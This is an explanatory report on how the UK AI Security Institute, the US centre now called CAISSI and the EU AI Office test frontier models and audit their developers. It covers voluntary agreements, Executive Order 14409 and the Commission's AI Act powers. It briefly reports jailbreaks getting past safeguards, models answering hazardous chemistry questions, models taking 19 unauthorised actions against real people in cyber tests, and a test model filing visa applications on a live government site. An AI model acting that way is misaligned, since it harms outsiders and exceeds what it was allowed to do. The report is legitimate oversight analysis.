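# How governments test and audit frontier AI developers over time

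## What government testing of frontier AI is, and who does it

In government testing of frontier AI, public bodies examine the most capable AI models and check the claims of the companies that make them. The three most important bodies are the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the United States, and the AI Office of the European Commission. All three are young. Ian Hogarth, AISI's first chair, recalled in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the responsible British department had only one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards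 and Technology (NIST), which is the federal measurement agency.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its developer is the company that trains it and decides on its release. The set of frontier models changes every few months, which makes the term hard to define in a rule. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, acknowledges that the term is contested and allows the institute to cover narrower systems with a high potential for harm. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a numerical threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise.

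An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, the company Scale AI developed DualChem in partnership with the American centre. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, and Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the models were generally right about half the time and the best about 67% of the time. It also reported that models usually answered questions even when they flagged them as potentially dangerous.

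The accuracy figures measure capability, while the readiness to answer reflects safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. Testers often want safeguards disabled when they measure capability, since a refusal hides what the model knows, and fully in place when they measure how well the safeguards hold. They test safeguards by red-teaming, which means playing the attacker and trying to get the model to misbehave. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the safeguards. When AISI tested publicly available models in April 2024, it found that even basic jailbreaks worked.

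Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. A model that completes a task has shown that it can, but one that fails under one tester's conditions might succeed with a more patient tester. The British founding paper already named evaluators' underestimation of capabilities as a research problem. By the summer of 2026, researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured it, reporting on the institute's *Blog* that raising the usual caps on computing effort changed how capable AI agents appeared, how hard the tasks they could solve were, and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving.

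An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims, practices or compliance with rules. It may include evaluations, but it examines the company. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests a product when it runs cars with dummies inside into walls, a comparison that the Associated Press drew in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Inspectors would be auditing the carmaker if they compared its records of brake tests with what it told customers, which they could do without testing a car. Auditors of an AI developer might similarly check whether the company ran the tests it described, or whether anyone follows up the alerts from its monitoring system.

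Government testing of AI differs from government testing of cars in its consequences. The highway agency sets national safety standards, whereas the British department wrote that its institute's evaluations would not be pass/fail tests and that the institute would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions.

### Why one test before release is not enough

AI testing also differs from car crash testing because a model keeps changing after its first test, and so do the ways people use it. The car a customer buys is practically the same as the one that was tested.

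Developers update models, sometimes without changing the name. In November 2024 AISI and its American counterpart published a joint pre-deployment evaluation (a test done before a model's public release) of what Anthropic called an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later AISI reported on a pre-release snapshot of another Anthropic model, Opus 4.5. A snapshot is a copy saved at one moment, so if training continues afterwards, the released model may behave differently from the one tested.

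Developers and customers also give models new tools, which change the risks. A model that could only write text in a chat window becomes an agent when it gets a browser, a way to run code and permission to work through a long task without a person prompting each step. A question-and-answer test would not measure the abilities it gains. Hogarth's team was already building tests for agents in May 2024. But in November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there was no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for jobs as simple as booking a flight. Testers who check only whether the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

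A developer's staff can use a new model for coding or research for weeks or months before customers get it, and some models never reach customers. A test timed to the launch comes too late to prevent harm that starts inside the company before then. American agencies now treat this period as a separate source of risk. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. The National Law Review described these practices in *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

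A model's test results can go out of date even if nobody changes the model, because attackers find new methods. In February 2026, AISI's red team published an automated technique that produced jailbreaks against the best-defended systems then available. A safeguard that held up in January might well have failed in March.

Not every small update needs a full round of testing, and testing them all would overwhelm any public body. Someone has to judge which changes matter, and the developer's employees are best placed to do that.

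### The three public bodies

AISI grew out of a meeting in Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them, as The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The government had already announced a Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department asked the institute to evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It also said explicitly that the institute was not a regulator.

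On 14 February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The founding paper had also listed biased outputs, psychological harm and effects on democracy among the risks. The institute's later research was broader than the new name suggests, and included work on whether chatbots misinform voters and on models' tendency to flatter their users.

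In 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the parent department of the AI Security Institute (AISI), as Verdict recounted in *The fall of DSIT*. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, according to the Cabinet Office's 22 July fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute now describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

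The American body began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order of President Joe Biden. It has always been housed in NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Its original task was to advance AI safety through research, evaluation and guidelines for evaluation, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. It gathered a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, unions and non-profits to help. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order after returning to office, and on 3 June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

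The centre's mission changed along with its name. Lutnick made it industry's main point of contact in the federal government, told it to assess foreign as well as American systems, and asked it to guard against regulation abroad that he considered burdensome. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, criticised the new mission for moving away from the institute's earlier collaboration with academia and civil society. The centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities relevant to national security. Its main concerns are cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons.

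The centre got its third name in the autumn of 2026, but little else about it seems to have changed. In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", while keeping the existing legal definition for the time being, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. By 12 October news reports were calling the centre CAISSI. The tasks on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 almost item for item, with "SI" in place of "AI". It is less clear where the centre sits in practice. The same week, CNA carried a report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials out of the Commerce Department.

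The European Commission created the EU AI Office through a January 2024 decision, within DG CONNECT, its directorate-general for digital policy. The office has not been renamed or moved since. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, and the Commission can require a developer to cooperate and fine one that refuses, whereas AISI and CAISI depend mainly on developers' consent.

Private evaluators such as METR, a research non-profit in California, also test frontier models, usually by agreement with the developer. They sometimes review a developer's own assessment of its risks. The Associated Press noted that developers can limit the evaluators' access or skip the evaluations.

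### Chronology

- **November 2023:** Britain founds the AI Safety Institute; the United States establishes its own.
- **January 2024:** The European Commission creates the EU AI Office.
- **November 2024:** The British and American institutes publish a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- **February 2025:** AISI becomes the AI Security Institute.
- **June 2025:** The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
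- **May 2026:** CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **July 2026:** The British government assigns AISI to the Cabinet Office.
- **August 2026:** The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin to apply under the AI Act's timetable; the White House finalises a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.
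- **October 2026:** CAISI, by now CAISSI, issues guidance with two security agencies on incidents in training and evaluation.
- **30 November 2026:** Downing Street publishes a letter to the prime minister from the AI Security Institute (2026).

### What the developer knows and the tester does not

A developer's staff know roughly what data went into a model, which internal tests went badly, what happened when colleagues started using it, and which version will ship. An outside tester starts with whatever the developer hands over. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry, and their standard example is the used car, whose seller knows more about its faults than the buyer does.

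The highway agency buys its test cars from ordinary dealers so that the manufacturer cannot pick a good one. Government testers cannot buy an unreleased AI model this way. It runs on computers that the developer controls, and unless a law or an agreement provides otherwise, the developer decides which copy the testers get, for how long, and with which safeguards removed. NIST reported in May 2026 that developers "frequently" help testers by supplying versions with reduced or removed safeguards, though developers decide each time whether to do so.

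The terms of access affect how much a clean result is worth. A dangerous ability that testers find is real even if their access was limited, but when they find nothing, a longer look or a later version of the model might have changed the result. The developer may be the only party able to say whether it would have. Even a company acting in good faith can, under pressure to launch, fail to mention a detail whose importance only the testers would have seen.

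The gap is narrower when a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with enough computing power can then run and study the model without asking permission. CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026. But testers start only after the model is released, and the weights come with no record of how the company trained it.

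On some questions, the government knows more than the developers. Judging whether a model's advice would really help someone build a weapon requires knowledge that states keep secret, so the British department argued in 2023 that only governments could run evaluations related to national security. It also acknowledged that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and that no outsider could verify the results. The leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access, but the department said only that it would seek the same for the new institute.

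## Voluntary testing agreements in the United States and Britain

In 2023, leading companies pledged to give the British taskforce priority access to their models, but the pledges did not specify which models they would share, how early, or what the testers could do with what they learned. A testing agreement sets some of these terms in writing. It is voluntary because no law requires the developer to sign, though some of its terms, such as a promise to protect trade secrets, may well bind those who sign.

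### What an agreement has to settle

A testing agreement needs to define which models and risks it covers. The US AI Safety Institute made its first two agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave NIST access to "major new models from each company prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The word "major" leaves room for disagreement, since a developer could consider an update minor when the testers would want to see it. The timing of access is also unclear for a model that stays inside the company, because it has no public release.

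If testers get a model months before release, the developer has time to fix the problems they find but will probably keep training the model, so the results may not apply to the released version. If testers get it in the last week, the model is close to the final version, but the developer learns of any problems after it has set a launch date.

Confidentiality terms protect the developer, whose unreleased model would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services. They have to cover break-ins and insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access leaks or steals information. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems could become a target if they held sensitive details about models. It also expected participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results.

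The agreement has to cover intellectual property as well as confidentiality, because an agency can keep a model secret and still use it in ways its owner did not intend. For example, a model that finds software flaws is useful to a government with a lot of old software, so the agreement has to settle whether officials may only test the model or may also use it for their own work. The government also needs to keep its test questions secret, since a developer that obtained them could train its next model on the answers.

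Testers also need terms for reporting what they find. NIST said in May 2026 that its agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", which implies that companies need not act on the findings. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. They evidently allowed some results to be published, since the British and American institutes released their joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024.

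The May 2026 announcement includes nothing about how either side can end an agreement, who owns the results, or who may veto their publication. A termination clause may matter less here than in a commercial contract, because a developer that has promised only to cooperate can in practice leave by sending its next model late or not at all.

Outsiders can read some of the American documents in full but know others only from official summaries or leaks. The last row of the table lists a pledge about companies' internal controls, which is more relevant to auditing than to government tests.

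| Document | Date | Companies | What the public has |
|---|---|---|---|
| First testing agreements | 2024, later renegotiated | OpenAI, Anthropic | Official descriptions |
| New CAISI agreements | 5 May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | A press release |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | None named | The full text |
| Voluntary framework | Complete by 1 August 2026 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft | Accounts from unnamed sources, as of 10 September 2026 |
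| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | The text, on Trump's Truth Social account |

### The American agreements

Under Biden, leading companies had volunteered to share details of their models with the new institute, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic made that promise more definite for those two companies. Other frontier developers had no such agreements.

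The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed their terms. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said CAISI had renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 strategy. NIST did not list which clauses had changed. It said one purpose of the agreements was to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", which fits CAISI's newer task of assessing foreign systems.

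Under these agreements, CAISI can test a model before its public release, assess it again afterward, and do other research with the developer. Without the provision for assessment after release, testers would have no agreed way to retest a model when an update or a new jailbreak had made their first results out of date.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which are secure facilities and computers where cleared staff can work with secret information. These are needed because a test question can itself be secret. For example, if a question about a nerve agent reveals what the government knows about making one, testers cannot type it into a system whose logs the developer's staff can read. Model versions from developers with reduced or removed safeguards are also useful in these tests.

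CAISI does not have all the expertise this work requires, so it convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists from several agencies. NIST said that evaluators from across the government may take part in tests and that they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. A weapons specialist could then judge whether an answer is dangerous while CAISI's staff run the model. NIST did not say how often other agencies take part.

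CAISI's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations appears to include assessments after release, and NIST gave no breakdown by developer, risk or date. Several of the evaluations could concern the same model. CAISI clearly had a working routine by the spring of 2026, but the figure does not show how many frontier models were released without a government test.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

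Four weeks after NIST's announcement, Trump issued an executive order that opened a second route for testing and put security agencies in charge of it. The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that it would give Mythos, a model with a strong ability to find software flaws, to selected partners first so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Binary Breakaway's blog post *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) traces the order to that decision.

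Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register printed it three days later. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, 60 days to set up the testing scheme. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, the parent of the centre that already had agreements with developers, but NIST did not get a leading role.

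The agencies first had to build a classified process for benchmarking a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other officials of the War Department. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

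The order contains no score, quantity of computing power or other public criterion, so a developer has to ask whether its model is covered. By contrast, a developer can calculate whether its model exceeds the European threshold. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because published hacking tasks would soon enter training data and would show adversaries what worries the agencies. The scheme is also narrower than CAISI's work, because a model with alarming biological knowledge but ordinary hacking skills would apparently fall below the order's threshold.

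The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, because they have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already work under government contracts.

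Once the benchmark exists, a developer may volunteer for three things:

1. It can ask the government to determine whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

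The 30 days in the second item are counted back from the date trusted partners receive the model, although news reports often shortened the item to "30 days before release", which suggests the public launch. If a developer planned to give a covered model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 March 2027, government access could begin on 30 January. The public might get the model in April or in the autumn, because the order does not set how long only trusted partners have it. The order says "up to" 30 days, so a two-day review would also fit the text.

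The order also does not specify what happens after a bad result. The section neither authorizes delaying a release nor requires the developer to fix anything. The Congressional Research Service identified further gaps that could arise if major developers decline to take part, the agencies define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

The final clause of Section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. An agency therefore cannot cite Section 3 as authority for blocking a launch. But the clause does not remove agencies' powers under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves, and a later order or an Act of Congress could replace it. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the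 government, so a company that felt pressed into a review could not sue on the basis of the order alone.

Trump had come close to signing an earlier version. On 21 May, New Kerala's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026) relayed a CNN report that he might sign within hours and that one draft had a 90-day review window, though the length was still under discussion. The administration then abandoned the signing. The law firm Pillsbury noted reports that officials had edited the order to address industry's concerns. A cut from 90 days to 30 would be a substantial concession.

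*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, saw less change and called the signed order practically the same document. The government would still set the standard for a covered model, and developers would still work with it voluntarily on who got early access. BGR suggested that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump ally, had won a delay but lost the larger argument. The two assessments are compatible if the negotiators shortened the review but kept its structure. However, the 90-day figure comes from unnamed sources and describes only one draft.

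### The framework of August 2026

The agencies had until 1 August to turn this outline into a working framework. On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline but would not describe the result, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The article also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, published just before an industry briefing on 4 August, reported that those three companies and Meta were still waiting to see details. The draft the three companies had read may have differed from the final text.

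Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order made the benchmark secret but did not specify whether the framework should be secret too. A White House official told Axios that unclassified material was not necessarily something the administration would "broadcast".

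Outsiders know about the framework's contents mostly from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers models that are closed-source (the developer does not release the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The sources said that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Submitting late makes it more likely that the government tests the version customers will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix problems.

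During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) took this to mean that a company's own staff could make only restricted use of their model while the government examined it. If she is right, the framework would cover some of the internal use before launch, which a test timed to the launch misses. The reported wording is too brief to confirm her reading.

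The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Nolan pointed out that this leaves out the models that most worry officials in Washington, which come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. CAISI can still test such models after release, which narrows the gap, but nobody can recall published weights if a test finds a problem.

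Some smaller American developers feared that customers would turn to closed models that seemed to have the government's approval, and firms that had not been at the briefing did not know whether they could submit a model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the text published, writing that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argued for moving oversight to a civilian agency, where people could see and question it.

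By early September, a coalition from the left and right was asking for the AI review framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists was still asking for public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

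### How Britain tests without a statute

AISI's testing is not based on an Act of Parliament. A British department can make agreements with companies without one, much as any other organisation can, and it can spend its budget on researchers and computers to do the tests. But it cannot compel anyone without legislation, so AISI can test a model before release only if the developer chooses to take part.

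The institute's published results show that Anthropic and OpenAI take part and give it far more access than an ordinary customer gets. Nolan reported that in July 2026 AISI ran cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with important safety filters switched off. In those tests the models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. A tester and a developer cannot consent on behalf of these outsiders, and a well-drafted agreement would have to specify who must warn them and who pays for any damage.

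At some point the Trump administration asked developers, including the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with AISI before release. It had reversed that decision by 11 October 2026, when the Telegraph reported the change, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. The request exposed a weakness in the British arrangement, because a developer willing to have its model tested in London might still withhold it at its own government's request.

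In August it was unclear whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner under Executive Order 14409, and British officials did not answer repeated questions about it from Axios. If AISI can get access to a covered model only as a trusted partner, it will normally have to wait until the American review ends. If developers can give AISI access directly, as the October reversal suggests, the two governments could test the same model at the same time and compare results.

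### Whether "voluntary" will stay voluntary

According to press accounts, the administration only asked developers to bypass AISI. Yet The Straits Times described the reversal as letting developers share models "without running afoul" of the administration, which suggests the request may have worked like a rule. American law firms had raised a similar doubt about Executive Order 14409 within weeks of its signing.

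Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but highlighted the institutions it was building, including the NSA's classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. The firm called this the administration's first direct engagement with testing before deployment, which overlooks CAISI's agreements from the previous month. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) said the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight and advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

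Law firms earn money by warning clients about new obligations, so their alarm alone is weak evidence. But their advice may still have an effect. If the large developers set aside a month for government review in every launch plan, investors and customers will come to expect it, and a company that leaves it out will have to explain why.

Developers could also face more direct pressure to accept an invitation. TechTarget questioned whether the review would be voluntary in practice for companies that hold or are bidding for federal contracts. In June 2026 the administration used export restrictions to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor may well prefer to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' compliance with the order. Adam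 Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told his readers to expect a "de facto licensing regime", as quoted by Nolan.

Thierer's phrase overstates the evidence. A licensing regime stops a company from selling a product until an official approves it. The order states that it imposes no such requirement, and the leaked descriptions of the framework mention no approval at the end of the 30 days. Showing that the scheme works like a licence would require a case in which a developer lost contracts or market access because it declined a review.

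Events since August support a weaker version of the claim, that officials still call the agreements "voluntary" but attach more expectations to them. In the accord of 29 September, the chief executives of five companies and a co-founder of OpenAI committed their firms to four layers of control: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord leaves open the possibility that these measures could later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

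CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies set dates for these promises on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The board committee's first review is also due by the end of January, but the companies say only that they "will aim" to meet that date. None of this obliges them to give the government a model before release, but it shows how quickly a pledge can gain deadlines and progress meetings.

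Incident reporting moved further toward a requirement, at least in tone. After Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted visa applications on a live State Department website, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said on 9 October that developers must report incidents immediately. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says the group called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but announced no sanctions or means of monitoring compliance. Within days the group had assigned Emil Michael, a senior War Department official, to design a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

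In ten practices published on 16 October, NIST and the two security agencies asked developers to meet their existing legal reporting duties and to voluntarily share further information on AI incidents and near-misses, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. So the White House was calling disclosure a duty while the agencies that would receive much of the information were still requesting it on a voluntary basis.

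The law firms were probably right that developers are expected to accept reviews, at least the few large developers of closed models that attend White House meetings and sell to federal agencies. These companies can lawfully decline a review, but they seem to face growing pressure not to. There is less sign of such pressure on small companies or those that publish their models' weights, and some of these companies wanted to be invited.

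## Legal powers to demand access and audits

The European Commission can demand access to models without developers' consent, which AISI and CAISI need. Its powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and cover every provider (roughly, developer) of a general-purpose model on the European market. American states have passed narrower laws that mostly require companies to publish and report information. British ministers have defended voluntary testing but have not ruled out legislation.

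### The Commission's powers, step by step

The Act gives the Commission powers ranging from requesting documents to ordering a model off the market. The AI Office carries out most of this work, while the Commission takes the formal decisions.

The mildest power is to request information. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, current to 27 July 2026, lets the Commission ask for the documentation the Act obliges a developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect an infringement first. The scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its own tasks. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer,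 in which they can settle what the documents should cover.

A request of this kind produces documents. To examine the model itself, the AI Office must use Article 92, which allows an evaluation if the developer's information was insufficient to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk at European level, in particular after the scientific panel has raised a "qualified alert". The panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, require at least a simple majority for such an alert because of its possible consequences for the company. In both cases, the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may then demand access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send queries to the model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can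 send its own staff or appoint independent experts.

If the Commission does not like what it finds, Article 93 lets it request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models, such as documentation;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern";
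- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request mitigation of a systemic risk, but the text does not require one before a recall, even though a recall is much harsher. A company facing a recall without a prior evaluation would presumably argue in court that the measure was neither necessary nor appropriate. The company can also avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make these commitments binding and close the matter.

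The Commission can enforce these powers with fines under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure only matters for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's substantive rules, ignores an information request, gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a requested measure. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

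These articles compel access by penalizing companies that refuse it. They do not let officials enter a company's offices or copy a model's weights without the company's cooperation. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

### How deep the access goes

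The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July and in force from 10 August, broadly interprets the Act's open-ended phrase "further appropriate technical means". The Commission may ask for model weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. It may also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the list is not exhaustive. A developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can specify how fast the model has to respond. On paper, this is white-box access (access to a model's weights and internal activations), and it goes well beyond what a developer has to offer under a voluntary agreement.

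The Commission can also keep the test questions from the developer by telling it to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require.

Industry had opposed several of these provisions in draft. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the response of a trade association for computer and communications companies, called the access "unlimited" and wanted API access to be the preferred method, with deeper access only as a last resort. It also pointed out that the Act obliges developers of the riskiest models to protect them against theft, and that a company without logs cannot see who has been in its systems. This objection is serious, because an intruder or a dishonest evaluator would leave fewer traces during a test with logging disabled. CCIA Europe suggested using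 controlled testing environments to keep both the logs and the secrecy. The final regulation retains the power but does not rule out such an arrangement.

CCIA Europe got part of what it wanted on other points. The draft gave companies at least 14 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before a fine. CCIA Europe asked for four weeks, and the final version gives them at least 21 days, which can be extended. Companies can now submit reasoned observations if they think an appointed expert lacks independence or expertise, but the Commission only has to consider ending the appointment if the evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" supports the company. The written reply is still limited to 50 pages, but annexes of evidence do not count.

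The biggest remaining legal dispute concerns interim measures. The regulation lets the Commission impose these before it opens formal proceedings, if the matter is urgent and there is a prima facie finding of an infringement. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act grants no such power over general-purpose models, and that an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the law it implements. It also objected that companies had no right to be heard first. The final regulation kept the provision without adding that right. If the Commission ever uses it against a major model, the dispute will very likely reach the Court of Justice.

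The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step, including a simple request for documents, restarts this period, up to a total of ten years in most cases. So a developer that has answered a request and heard nothing more could still be fined.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but its articles say little about how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted for the Commission by independent experts and published in July 2025, provides the details. Developers can choose whether to sign it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office writes that the office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

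The chapter on safety and security calls for signatories to send the AI Office a model report before they put a model on the market. The report explains how the company assessed the model's risks, which safeguards it applied and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The company has to update the report when something material changes, so the office has a written record to compare with later versions of the model.

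Signatories also promise to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. A company may skip the external evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched properly and could not find a suitable evaluator. The company appoints the evaluators, which may be private organisations.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has described this more strictly. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she told Portuguese journalists that the AI Act requires outside experts to test very capable models. The Act's articles require evaluation and adversarial testing, while the Code makes the use of outside experts the normal expectation. The difference would matter for a developer that has not signed the Code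 and claims that its internal testing is good enough. It matters less for signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and under Article 101 the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

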